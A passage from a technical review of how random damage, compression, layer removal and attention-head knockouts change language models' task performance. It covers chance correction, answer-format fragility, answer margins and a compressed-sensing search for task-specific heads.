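Most of the extra fragility of the two templates came from failures to follow the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the twice format broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer, so about two thirds of all errors in this format were failures of form alone. Only 0.2% of the errors with bare answers broke the required form. When a damaged model failed a question in the twice format, it got the same question right as a bare answer 69% of the time. The opposite happened in 1–4% of cases.

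Wang and Bagci also rescored every output for content, ignoring the template. Fragility relative to choosing was then 1.45 for bare answers, 1.64 for JSON and 1.93 for writing twice. Producing an answer is still more fragile than recognising one, but by much less. The real gap may be somewhat wider, because this scoring is lenient for the written formats. For tasks without listed options, it accepts the right answer anywhere in the output.

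The same pattern appeared in function calling, where a model must write a command that other software can run. Format failures made up 68% of the errors caused by damage, and 77% of the commands that failed on format had the right function and arguments. Strict scoring made the task look 2.3 times as fragile as content scoring did.

Nobody has explained why writing an answer twice is the most fragile format. Length alone doesn't explain it, since the JSON template has more characters to get right, and four explanations that Wang and Bagci specified in advance all failed. Their trial runs also suggest that content and format aren't fully separable. Models took "write the number twice" as a request to repeat one of the numbers being added, so the researchers had to reword the instruction. In an earlier experiment, the format seems to have disturbed the calculation itself, because even the undamaged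 Mistral 7B got the content right on only 25% of two-number additions when it had to write the answer twice.

The answer format matters for knockouts as well as for random damage. If a model fails at arithmetic in JSON after losing an attention head, the head may have helped compute the sum or close the bracket. Asking for the same sums as bare answers would help distinguish the two. Similarly, some small models have heads that matter for answering multiple-choice questions in general.

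### What counts as chance in a written answer

When a model writes its answer to a question with four listed options, the right value of *k* isn't obvious. A damaged model scores 25% if it still writes one of the four letters at random, but 0% if it prints only backslashes. The floor therefore depends on how the damage affects the model's output, and it can change as the dose rises.

Wang and Bagci set chance at one divided by the number of options for questions that list options or ask for a yes or no, and at zero for other questions. Nine of their 16 tasks are of the first kind. They also preregistered a check, fixing the analysis and passing mark beforehand, in which they set chance to zero for every written answer. The order in which tasks failed was still shared between damages, but choosing was more robust than writing a bare answer in only five of the eight models, below the passing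 mark of seven.

The value of *k* can decide which format looks more robust. In a made-up example, the intact model scores 80% on a four-option test both ways, and damage lowers its accuracy to 55% when it chooses and 50% when it writes the letter. If *k* is 25% for both, choosing keeps 55% of the corrected score and writing keeps 45%. If *k* is zero for writing, writing keeps 63% and looks more robust. When the researchers scored for content and kept the original chance levels, choosing was more robust in all eight models. For tasks with listed options, the advantage of choosing therefore depends partly on the assumed value of *k*. This problem doesn't arise for capitals or sums, because *k* is zero for written answers anyway.

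### Testing whether only the writing failed

If a damaged model can no longer write correct answers, a researcher can still score the probabilities it gives to possible answers. In the basin experiments, these scores fell smoothly where grades for written answers had stayed flat and then collapsed. They can also show whether a model still has an ability when it can no longer write out the answers.

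Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic in Qwen2.5 7B in two ways, with problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. In one, the model had to give the correct digit a higher probability than the other nine. In the other, it wrote an answer freely and the researchers extracted the number.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Most probable digit | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
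| After retraining | 74% | 59% |

Guessing a digit gives 10% accuracy, so the pruned model kept 31% of its chance-corrected score on the digit test. It kept 28% on the written test, where guessing gives 0%. The losses are almost equal, which supports the researchers' conclusion that removing the layers damaged the model's arithmetic itself and not just its ability to write out an answer.

Across three models, average accuracy on the digit test was 72.5% before pruning and 51.1% after pruning and retraining. By Wang and Bagci's calculation, this is a corrected loss of 34%, within the 24–41% range of the retrained models' losses on multiple-choice benchmarks. These results don't show that arithmetic is especially hard to restore.

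Sorting a model's errors by type is another way to find out what failed. Shrestha and colleagues took 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and retrained one, and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label each error. They concluded that calculation accounted for a larger share of the failures after pruning and retraining. Pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors went from 67 to 66 and failures of formatting or answer extraction fell from 18 to 6.

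These figures are shares of each model's errors, though, and the pruned model made far more errors. The intact model failed about 11% of the GSM8K questions and the pruned one about 71%. As a share of all questions, logic errors rose from about 7% to 47%, and pure calculation errors from 1.5% to 16%. Logic errors account for most of the additional failures. Formatting and extraction failures rose only from about 2% to 4% of questions, so strict grading explains little of the loss.

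### Published rankings after correction

Wang and Bagci reviewed 20 published studies of damaged or degraded models and could recompute a ranking of tasks by fragility in 13 of them. In nine of these rankings, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. Two rankings that the original researchers had measured within a single format held up.

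The audit has some weaknesses. Its authors read some values from graphs, with errors of up to three points, and the corrected results tend to support the shared order of failure they were arguing for. Some of the studies didn't damage weights; one made the prompt longer instead. Three of the studies that did damage weights removed whole layers, and these can be examined more closely in the original papers.

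Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed the layers that changed the residual stream least, about a quarter of each model's parameters. In the two models with 7 billion parameters, the ability to write summaries collapsed. Llama 2 7B's score on the summarization benchmark XSum fell from 19.4 to 0.67, while its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, rose slightly. The two 13B models behaved differently:

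| Model | Task | Intact | Pruned | Retention | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | XSum | 23.45 | 17.59 | 75% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | BoolQ | 82.39 | 62.48 | 76% | 39% |
| Baichuan2 13B | XSum | 25.02 | 15.14 | 61% | 61% |
| Baichuan2 13B | BoolQ | 77.89 | 62.54 | 80% | 45% |

Measured by retention, summarization did about as badly as BoolQ in one model and worse in the other. After correction, with *k* set to 50% for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, BoolQ did worse than summarization in both models.

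The audit counts this as a reversal, which is only partly fair, because summarization is still by far the more damaged task in the 7B models after correcting for chance. If the difference between the 7B and 13B models is stable, it is a real difference between models, but Wang and Bagci note that a later version of the paper reports different summarization results.

Even 50% may be too low a floor for BoolQ. About 62% of its answers are yes, so a model that always says yes scores 62%, and both pruned 13B models ended within half a point of that. A pruned Mamba model, which has a different architecture, scored 62.2% at three levels of pruning. We can't tell from the scores alone whether these models answered yes to everything. If they did, the two 13B models had lost nearly all their ability on this task, and the corrected scores of 39% and 45% are still far too high.

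The models that Shrestha and colleagues retrained kept much more of their scores on multiple-choice benchmarks than on written ones, with gaps in retention of 0.27 to 0.40. After the audit's correction for guessing, the gaps shrink to between 0.06 and 0.25. Roughly half of the apparent advantage of multiple choice came from points that a guesser would also have earned.

The result that held up best comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They pruned Llama 2 70B by removing blocks of layers whose input and output vectors were similar. MMLU accuracy hardly changed until they had removed more than 40% of the layers, while GSM8K accuracy fell from the start. The deeper layers may matter for reasoning, or just for any task where the model has to write at length before answering.

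The model had to write out its reasoning before answering the MMLU questions too, to test whether long answers alone explain the fall in GSM8K. The MMLU curve stayed flat, so answer length alone doesn't explain it. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, also fell from the start even though it is multiple choice.

The HellaSwag result is stronger evidence than the MMLU control. With written reasoning, the intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU, compared with 69% without it. The 43% score is 18 points above chance, too low to meet Wang and Bagci's requirement for including a task, and a flat curve means less when the score has so little room to fall. HellaSwag and ordinary MMLU are both multiple choice with four options, so differences in chance level or the need to write can't explain why only one of them fell.

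### Rules for scoring

Wang and Bagci recommend comparing fragility within one answer format, correcting for chance, and reporting template failures separately from wrong answers. The cases above suggest some further precautions:

- Publish the raw scores and the value of *k* along with the corrected scores. For written answers to questions with listed options, repeat the calculation with *k* at zero.
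- Work out what a model would score by always giving the most common answer, and treat any damaged score near that level as a possible total loss.
- Leave out tasks on which the intact model is close to guessing.
- If a written score collapses, test the same items by likelihood before concluding that the ability is gone.
- Count each type of error as a share of all questions, since shares of the errors can hide a large rise.

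## Which tasks fail first under random damage

When damage is scattered at random over a whole network, short-answer tasks fail in nearly the same order whatever form the damage takes. Wang and Bagci showed this with the four kinds of random damage and three compression methods described earlier. They tested eight models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini. Each model answered 300 questions from each of 16 tasks in four answer formats, giving 64 scores for every dose. The study covers more than 1,100 combinations of model, damage and dose.

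### One exponent per task

For each combination of model and damage, Wang and Bagci separately fitted *c* ≈ exp(−*n* · *h*), the formula they also used to compare answer formats. The formula is a rank-one model because, in a table of −log *c* with tasks as rows and doses as columns, each entry is the task's fragility exponent *n* times the dose's strength *h*.

If addition has twice the exponent of recalling capitals, the formula predicts that addition will keep 64% of its score (0.8²) when recalling capitals keeps 80%, and 25% when recalling capitals keeps 50%. It also predicts that the order of two tasks can never reverse as the damage gets heavier. Doubling every *n* and halving every *h* would leave these predictions unchanged, so only the ratios between exponents are meaningful.

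The formula explained 87–95% of the variance in −log *c* for noise, zeroing and neuron ablation, 74–88% for random layer removal and 70–93% for compression. The fit used only scores between 3% and 97% of the intact model's score, so it describes how tasks decline and leaves out any task that mild damage improves.

To compare tasks independently of their formats, the researchers modeled the logarithm of each exponent as the sum of a task effect and a format effect. This model explained a median of 89% of the variance. Changing the format can make a task several times as fragile, but it affects all tasks by about the same factor, so their ranking barely changes.

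### Agreement between damages and between models

Two damages produce the same order of failure if their task effects correlate, whatever the units of the doses:

| Task effects compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Two random damages, same model | 0.90 |
| Same random damage, different models | 0.83–0.91, depending on the damage |
| Compression and random damage, same model | 0.875 |
| Wanda, different models | 0.92 |
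| SparseGPT, different models | 0.93 |
| GPTQ, different models | 0.095 |

A few extreme tasks can produce a high correlation by themselves. Wang and Bagci therefore dropped the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, and the correlation between compression and random damage across the remaining tasks was still 0.73. With shuffled task labels, 95% of the correlations were below 0.18.

The order is less certain to hold in much larger models. Within the Qwen family, agreement between random damages fell from 0.96 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.76 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion.

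The order in which tasks fail is stable, but the order for individual questions is much less so. When the questions within a task were ranked by how often the model still got them right, the rankings from two kinds of damage agreed at only 0.26. Rankings from two runs of the same damage agreed hardly any better, so chance plays a large part in which questions fail.

Five companies trained these models separately, so there is no reason to expect weights at the same position in different models to do the same job. If tasks fail in the same order in all the models, that order is therefore unlikely to come from how the weights are laid out in any one of them.

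### The answer margin

The best predictor Wang and Bagci found was the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one in the undamaged model. Tasks with smaller average margins tended to fail earlier in every model, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. In the median model, the margin explained 63% of the variance in task effects.

A small calculation shows why margins matter. Suppose a network uses exactly the same weights for two tasks, and every question in both has two options. The intact model prefers the right option by a margin of 4 in the first task and 1 in the second. Damage to the shared weights adds a random amount to each gap, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2. An answer stays right as long as the gap stays positive, so the accuracies become

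Φ(4/2) = 0.98 and Φ(1/2) = 0.69

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. After correction for guessing, the first task keeps 95% of its score and the second keeps 38%. The second looks far more fragile, although both depend on the same weights and suffered the same damage.

Wang and Bagci derive a general relation between margin and fragility in four steps:

1. Let *m* be the margin of a question and *σ* the scale of the disturbance at some dose. The answer stays right while *m* + *σξ* > 0, where *ξ* is a random number whose distribution doesn't depend on the dose. The probability of this depends only on the ratio *m*/*σ*.
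2. For a task with typical margin *μ*, the corrected score is therefore *c* = *G*(*μ*/*σ*), where *G* is some function that increases with the ratio.
3. According to the rank-one model, −log *c* = *n* · *h*. So −log *G*(*μ*/*σ*) must be the product of one factor that depends only on the task and another that depends only on the dose.
4. Only a power law has this property. On a logarithmic scale, a function of log *μ* − log *σ* has to equal a function of log *μ* plus a function of log *σ*, and only a straight line can do that. Hence *n* ∝ *μ*<sup>−*β*</sup> and *h* ∝ *σ*<sup>*β*</sup> for some constant *β*.

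If the strength *h* grows with the variance of the disturbance, *σ*², then *β* is 2 and doubling a task's margin divides its exponent by four. Damage that halves one task's score would leave a task with twice the margin at 84% of its original score.

The median estimate of *β* over the eight models was 1.95, close to the expected value, but the estimates for single models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. The power law also depends on the rank-one model being exactly right, and normally distributed noise alone doesn't produce it. In the two-task example, the second task's exponent would be about 21 times the first's at a standard deviation of 2, but only about 4 times at a standard deviation of 4. Under the power law with *β* = 2, the ratio should be 16 at any dose. Real tasks contain questions with many different margins, which may reduce this discrepancy.

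The results for single questions are a more serious problem, since the derivation starts from them. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a question's margin predicted its survival fairly well when the model chose between options (0.55–0.66) but poorly when it wrote the answer (0.04–0.27). The researchers measured the margin against a few listed wrong answers, but a model writing its own answer can produce any token in its vocabulary.

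Still, the margin reflects more than task difficulty, since it predicted the order better than the intact model's accuracy did in six of seven models. When Wang and Bagci controlled for accuracy, the correlation between different models' task effects fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Controlling for the margin lowered it to 0.68. Margins therefore account for much, but not all, of the order that models share.

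Knowledge tasks also differ in how fragile they are, in line with their margins. Recalling the capitals of countries had one of the four largest margins in every model and was among the most robust tasks. MMLU questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology had middling margins and were more fragile than the average task. A study's conclusion about how fragile knowledge is would therefore depend on which of these tasks it used.

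### Steps and familiar answers

The number of steps in a task also affects how fragile it is. In all 20 combinations of model and damage that Wang and Bagci could test, adding three numbers was more fragile than adding two, and adding four was more fragile still.

Facts with rare answers tended to fail first. The models' training texts aren't public, so the researchers counted occurrences in Dolma, an open corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. For each fact the intact model knew, they measured survival, which is how often the damaged versions still got it right. For capitals, survival had a median rank correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital occur together. For SciQ, the correlation with the frequency of the answer was 0.38.

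As a control, the models also looked up three-digit codes listed in the prompt, which requires no recall. The frequency of the code hardly mattered in this task (0.08). For facts, the frequency effect appeared under each of the seven damages separately.

Whether a fact survives depends on how familiar the answer is, rather than the entity in the question. Frequently mentioned capitals survived better even among equally well-known countries, but how often a country was mentioned gave no advantage among capitals mentioned equally often. *The asymmetric harms of LLM compression*, by Wu and colleagues, grouped facts by the popularity of the entity in the question, which may explain why it found that compression spares facts about obscure entities.

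When a damaged model named the wrong capital, that capital was usually more frequent than the correct one. Such substitutions made up only 2–11% of wrong answers.

Wang and Bagci compare these results to semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease in which people lose their knowledge of words and objects. Patients lose their least familiar knowledge first, can often still recognise things they can no longer name, and tend to replace the right answer with a more familiar one. Earlier researchers had reproduced this pattern in artificial networks of 100 to 300 units, whichever part of the network they damaged. The damaged language models show the same three tendencies, including doing better at choosing an answer than at writing it.

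The comparison relies on published descriptions of patients, and Wang and Bagci don't claim that brains and language models share a mechanism. But it offers a familiar example of how the order in which things are lost can reflect how well they were learned instead of where they were stored.

### Predicting losses from other damage

If the order really belongs to the tasks, fragility measured under one kind of damage should predict the losses under another. Wang and Bagci measured each exponent under random damage, then compressed the models. To find out how strong the compression was, they used four calibration tasks and solved for *h*. For each of the other twelve tasks, with intact accuracy *a*<sub>0</sub> and chance level *k*, they predicted

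accuracy = *k* + (*a*<sub>0</sub> − *k*) · exp(−*n* · *h*)

The predictions were off by a median of 0.11 to 0.12 on the 0-to-1 accuracy scale. Assuming that every task loses the same share of its ability gave errors of 0.20 to 0.21. The researchers missed their target of 0.10, but two runs of the same random damage differ by 0.12, so there was little room to do better.

Replacing a model's own exponents with averages from other model families raised the errors only to between 0.117 and 0.125. A model's own profile of strengths and weaknesses therefore added little to what was already known about the tasks from other models.

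Random damage also predicted which individual facts compression would remove, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. The frequency of the answer was a weaker predictor (0.23 to 0.37), so something other than frequency also makes a fact robust.

### Where the shared order breaks down

GPTQ is the clearest exception among the compression methods. Within each model, the order under GPTQ resembled the order under random damage, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90, but the GPTQ orders of different models were almost unrelated. Measurement noise may be part of the reason, because the comparison between models has only six pairs and three or four GPTQ settings per model. The order under random rounding to two bits mostly agreed well with the order under other damage, but in Qwen2.5 7B the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42.

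Longer tasks are a second exception. Wang and Bagci tested four models on four such tasks: GSM8K with written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling. They damaged each model with noise and with Wanda, ranked each task among all of the model's scores, and checked whether its rank differed by more than 25 percentile points between the two. Ten of the 16 task-model pairs stayed within that limit, fewer than the 12 they had required. GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models, while instruction following was fairly robust everywhere.

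This limits the use of the shared order in studies that try to locate capabilities, because many of them rely on such mathematics and programming benchmarks. A researcher who finds that GSM8K is fragile under noise can't assume that it is also fragile under another kind of damage.

Concentrating the damage in one part of the network may change the order even for short answers. In a control experiment, Wang and Bagci removed consecutive layers just before the last one and compared the result with noise:

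| Model | Random damages with one another | Noise and late-layer removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.04 |

These values are correlations of task effects, as before. The effects of removing layers at random correlated well with those of noise, so the low values probably come from the positions of the removed layers rather than from layer removal itself. The researchers had planned to test this in at least five models, but only three had enough measurable tasks, so they count the test as failed.

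### Deep layers, knowledge and reasoning

When Gromov and colleagues removed 20% of Llama 2 70B's layers, GSM8K accuracy had already fallen from 50.0% to 10.6%, while MMLU accuracy was nearly unchanged. They suggest that shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge and that deep layers serve more complicated computations such as mathematical reasoning.

The method removes mostly deep blocks of layers, so the test doesn't compare deep layers with shallow ones. If removing an equally damaging block of shallow layers also hurt GSM8K before MMLU, the result would reflect the fragility of GSM8K rather than anything specific to deep layers. The share of layers that could be removed before MMLU performance broke down also varied widely, from about 20% in the Qwen models to around half in the Llama 2 models, so "deep" would have to mean something different in each family.

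Another of their experiments shows that a model can fail a task even though it still has the knowledge it needs. When Gromov and colleagues simply removed the deepest layers of Llama 2 70B except the last, MMLU accuracy quickly dropped almost to the level of guessing. A short round of training on ordinary web text restored most of the lost accuracy. So little general text is unlikely to have taught the model the answers again, and the researchers conclude that the training repaired the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

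Shrestha and colleagues provide a comparison between two choices of layers. They report results for Llama 3.1 8B with a quarter of its layers removed, either the ones that changed the residual stream least or the last ones in the network. The models were then retrained on instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with either the dataset's own answers or answers that the intact model had written. The table gives the share of the intact score that remained in mathematics (GSM8K) and summarization (XSum):

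| Layers removed | Answers used in retraining | GSM8K | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least change | Dataset's | 32% | 6% |
| Last | Dataset's | 45% | 64% |
| Least change | Intact model's | 72% | 86% |
| Last | Intact model's | 56% | 18% |

In the lower two rows, the choice of layers seems to determine which task suffers more. Removing the layers with the least change hurts mathematics more, and removing the last layers hurts summarization more. The upper two rows show the opposite pattern, so the lower two alone don't establish that summarization depends on the last layers. The order of the tasks here depends on the retraining as much as on the layers, so a repaired model's scores are weak evidence about what the missing layers did.

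Some of the collapse is reversible. With eight layers removed, the same Llama model solved only 0.9% of GSM8K problems. After Shrestha and colleagues retrained all its weights on GSM8K's training problems, it solved 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Unlike the web text, these problems could have taught the model the skill anew, so the recovery doesn't show that the ability survived the removal of the layers.

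### Reshaping the matrices

Damage can also follow a matrix's own structure instead of being random. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed the singular values of the up and down matrices in every MLP block. Any matrix can be written as a set of input directions, a matching set of output directions, and a singular value for each pair that sets how strongly the matrix amplifies it. The researchers kept the directions and replaced each singular value *σ*<sub>i</sub> with

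*σ*<sub>i</sub>′ = *g* · (*σ*<sub>i</sub>/*g*)<sup>1+*α*</sup>

where *g* is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A positive *α* stretches the differences between them and a negative *α* smooths them out. For example, a singular value ten times the mean becomes about 16 times the mean at *α* = 0.2 and about 6 times at *α* = −0.2.

Across three Llama and two Qwen models tested on 118 subtasks from four benchmark collections, some scores rose while others fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, smoothing with *α* = −0.15 raised accuracy on GSM8K without written reasoning from 32% to 55%, but lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45% to 32%. The rank-one model cannot describe a task that improves if its exponent is positive.

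The direction of the change mattered as well, as these average scores for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Benchmark | Smoothed (*α* = −0.2) | Intact | Stretched (*α* = +0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| BBH (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 39% | 45% | 35% |

Smoothing hurt MMLU-Redux more than stretching did, while stretching hurt BBH more. Correcting for guessing can't remove this crossover, because it only rescales each benchmark's results. The pattern is a double dissociation between two kinds of damage, but both kinds changed the same matrices in every layer, so it gives no evidence that the benchmarks depend on different layers or blocks. They might rely on different directions within the same matrices, but that would be a difference in location only if locations are defined as directions.

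Sensitivity also varied by model family, with the Llama models changing most on MMLU-Pro and the Qwen models on BBH. Luan and colleagues tried to explain the changes by how much each subtask relies on factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning, as labeled by another language model. These three labels accounted for 82% of the variance within MMLU-Pro but only 26% across all 118 subtasks.

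Some of the gains probably have little to do with capability. The larger Qwen model, Qwen3 30B, improved from 2% to 52% on a multiple-choice BBH task about the timing of events. The 2% is far below what guessing would score, which suggests that the intact model was failing to give its answer in the expected form.

The gain on GSM8K is harder to dismiss, since the number of wrong answers fell and format errors stayed at zero. But format errors could hardly occur, because the grader accepted the last number in the output if the model didn't mark its answer as instructed. The altered model may also have written out some steps despite being told not to. The same Llama model scored 50% on MATH, another mathematics benchmark, when it reasoned in writing and 21% when it didn't, so writing out even some of the steps could raise the score.

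These results are compatible with the shared order under random damage. Random noise affects all directions in a matrix alike, while the spectral change strengthens some and weakens others in a fixed pattern. Patterned damage can harm one task more than another even when it covers the whole network. Chen and colleagues also found this when they moved a model's weights along a direction that destroyed safety first.

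### Small weights and hard tasks

Researchers have treated differences in fragility between tasks as evidence of where knowledge is stored. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights from language models and found that performance fell sooner on harder tasks. They concluded that small weights, which many engineers had thought redundant, hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks.

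A simpler explanation is that harder tasks have smaller answer margins, so they should fail first under almost any damage, whether or not small weights have a special role. Yin and colleagues got similar results when they used Wanda and SparseGPT to choose which weights to remove, which fits this explanation at least as well as their own. A direct test would be to remove other weights, matching the overall harm, and check whether the harder tasks still fail first.

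Some of the difference also came from the scoring. One of their measures of difficulty was the number of options in a multiple-choice question, from two to four, and they reported losses as a share of the intact score without correcting for guessing. If a model scores 60% on both the two-option and four-option versions and then loses all its knowledge, random guessing would still earn it 83% of its original score with two options but only 42% with four. The four-option version would therefore look more fragile.

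Yin and colleagues also let the removed weights grow back during fine-tuning. These models did worse than models that kept the original small weights, even when those weights were frozen. This is good evidence that the trained values of small weights are useful, but not that these weights hold knowledge specifically for hard tasks.

### A baseline for claims about location

Because tasks differ so much in fragility, a larger loss in one task is evidence that the damaged part is especially important to that task only if the loss exceeds what we would expect from the task's fragility.

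Suppose arithmetic has three times the exponent of recalling capitals under random damage. A researcher then removes some attention heads, and the score for capitals falls to 90% of its intact level. If arithmetic is merely more fragile, its score should fall to about 73% (0.9³). Fragility would therefore explain nearly all of a fall to 70%, but not a fall to 30%. If the removal instead left arithmetic at 95% and cut capitals to 60%, the evidence that these heads have a special role, in this case in recalling capitals, would be stronger still, because the normally more robust task lost more.

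The prediction needs a margin of error. Wang and Bagci's forecasts typically missed by about 0.12 in accuracy, so a drop that is a few percentage points larger than predicted means little without repeated runs.

The baseline should also use the same kind of damage as the experiment. Exponents measured by adding noise to every weight may not apply when heads are removed, and the results for GPTQ and for long answers show that tasks don't always fail in the same order. For a claim about 20 heads, the best comparison is to remove many random sets of 20 heads, using the same tasks, answer formats and replacement values.

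## Finding the attention heads a task depends on

The strongest evidence that a capability depends on a small part of a language model comes from removing attention heads. Bair and colleagues call a head task-specific if removing it makes the model much worse at one task but does little harm to its performance on unrelated ones. They searched three Llama and three Qwen models for the five heads that matter most to each of four capabilities: mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming.

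### Testing heads one at a time

Knocking out a head means setting its output to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing the head's columns in the output matrix. The head's importance for a task is the accuracy the model loses on that task without it.

The simplest search removes each head in turn and selects the five whose removal lowers task performance most. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 1,024 evaluations. A greedy search permanently removes the most important head, tests all the others again, and repeats. Five rounds take about 5,120 evaluations, but the search can find a head that matters only when another is missing.

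It's easy to remove the wrong thing when zeroing a head. The output matrix mixes the results of all the heads in a layer, so the zeros have to go in before that step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that inserted them afterwards, which deletes a slice of every head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, the head effects measured with the faulty code had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from a corrected version, and the two versions had no heads in common among their top five.

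### Recovering each head's effect from random knockouts

Bair and colleagues found a much cheaper method in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. They remove a random set of heads, called a mask, measure the model's accuracy, and repeat this with 100 to 300 different masks. They then estimate the effect of every head at once from

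*y* = *Φx* + *ε*

Here *y* lists the accuracy measured with each mask. The table *Φ* has one row per mask and one column per head, with a 1 where the mask removes the head and a 0 where it doesn't. The unknown *x* lists the effect of removing each head, and *ε* is everything the equation leaves out.

With 100 masks and 1,024 heads, there are far more unknowns than measurements, so infinitely many values of *x* fit the data. To choose among them, the researchers use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the effects:

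*x̂* = argmin<sub>*x*</sub> (1/2*m*) ‖*y* − (*β*<sub>0</sub> + *Φx*)‖² + *λ*‖*x*‖<sub>1</sub>

where *m* is the number of masks, *β*<sub>0</sub> the baseline accuracy, ‖*x*‖<sub>1</sub> the sum of the absolute effects, and *λ* the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most effects to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

The method rests on two assumptions:

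- **Sparsity:** only a few heads matter much to the task. If *k* of *N* heads matter, the theory requires a number of masks proportional to *k* log(*N*/*k*), which is about 27 for five heads out of 1,024.
- **Additivity:** removing several heads costs roughly the sum of what removing each one costs. Any interaction between heads ends up in *ε* as noise.

The masks have to be small, because a model that has lost too many heads fails at everything. Most of the chosen settings removed 1–5% of the heads. For GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 100 masks removed about 20 heads, so each head was removed by only about two masks on average. With random masks, some heads would never have been removed. The researchers therefore also tried stratified masks, which remove every head about equally often, and found them more stable.

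Independent evidence on additivity comes from image classifiers. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed random sets of filters, fitted a linear regression to the results, and used it to predict the effect of removing new sets. When they removed 5% of the 22,720 filters in one network, the predictions correlated with the real outcomes at 0.65 on average, compared with only 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of removing each filter alone. The regression probably does better because it estimates each filter's effect while others are also missing, but 0.65 still leaves more than half the variance unexplained.

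In Llama 3.1 8B, the Lasso with 100 or 200 stratified masks did about as well as a full pass over single heads for mathematics and code, better for swearing and worse for rhyming:

| Search | Evaluations | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, five rounds | 5,120 | −55 | −20 | −88 | −59 |
| Single heads, one pass | 1,024 | −48 | −17 | −60 | −43 |
| Lasso, stratified masks | 100–200 | −48 | −16 | −85 | −35 |

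The numbers are percentage points lost after removing the top five heads.

The saving is smaller in practice because nobody knows the best settings beforehand. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three mask sizes and keeping whichever heads do the most damage when masked. Running all nine combinations from scratch would take 1,800 evaluations, more than testing each head once on its own.

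### How much the tasks lose

The next table shows how many points each task lost on average, out of the intact model's score, when the researchers removed that task's top five heads. Swearing is scored by the number of swear words the model produces, with the intact model's count set to 100.

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 of 79 | 12 of 58 | 80 of 100 | 18 of 66 |
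| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 of 66 | 10 of 46 | 36 of 100 | 20 of 67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 of 33 | 7 of 32 | 73 of 100 | 33 of 42 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23 of 46 | 36 of 36 | 33 of 100 | 30 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 of 83 | 35 of 38 | 61 of 100 | 28 of 39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32 of 64 | 49 of 54 | 22 of 100 | 17 of 29 |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU) fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with a loss of 36 points on GSM8K, so the effect isn't mainly an artefact of zeroing.

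A control experiment suggests that GSM8K's greater fragility alone is unlikely to explain its drop. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the general benchmarks by about one point on average, the same as removing the mathematics heads, but it lowered GSM8K by only 6 points instead of 41. After correcting for guessing, GSM8K was about three times as fragile as the general benchmarks under random removal. The exponent formula from Wang and Bagci's work predicts that GSM8K will keep about 93% of its score when the general loss is this size, but it kept only 48% after the mathematics heads were removed.

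The heads also matter for questions that weren't used to find them. In Llama 3.1 8B, perturbing the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, by 60 points, and perturbing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37. On Arithmetic, the model only rates possible answers instead of writing its own, so the drop there can't be just a failure to produce long, well-formed text.

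The transfer doesn't hold in every model. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score by more than two thirds but lowered the Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%. Those heads may support other skills that word problems need, such as reading the question or reasoning in steps.

The evidence for code is weaker. Removing code heads found with MBPP also lowered HumanEval scores by 16 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 4 in the 3B model and 2 in the 1B model. In the Qwen models, MBPP scores fell to 5% or below. Scores that low could mean that the models no longer wrote programs in a form the grader accepts. HumanEval can't rule this out, because it also requires the model to write programs. The average loss on the general benchmarks was small, but some losses were larger. For example, removing the code heads from Qwen2.5 7B lowered its HellaSwag score by 9 points.

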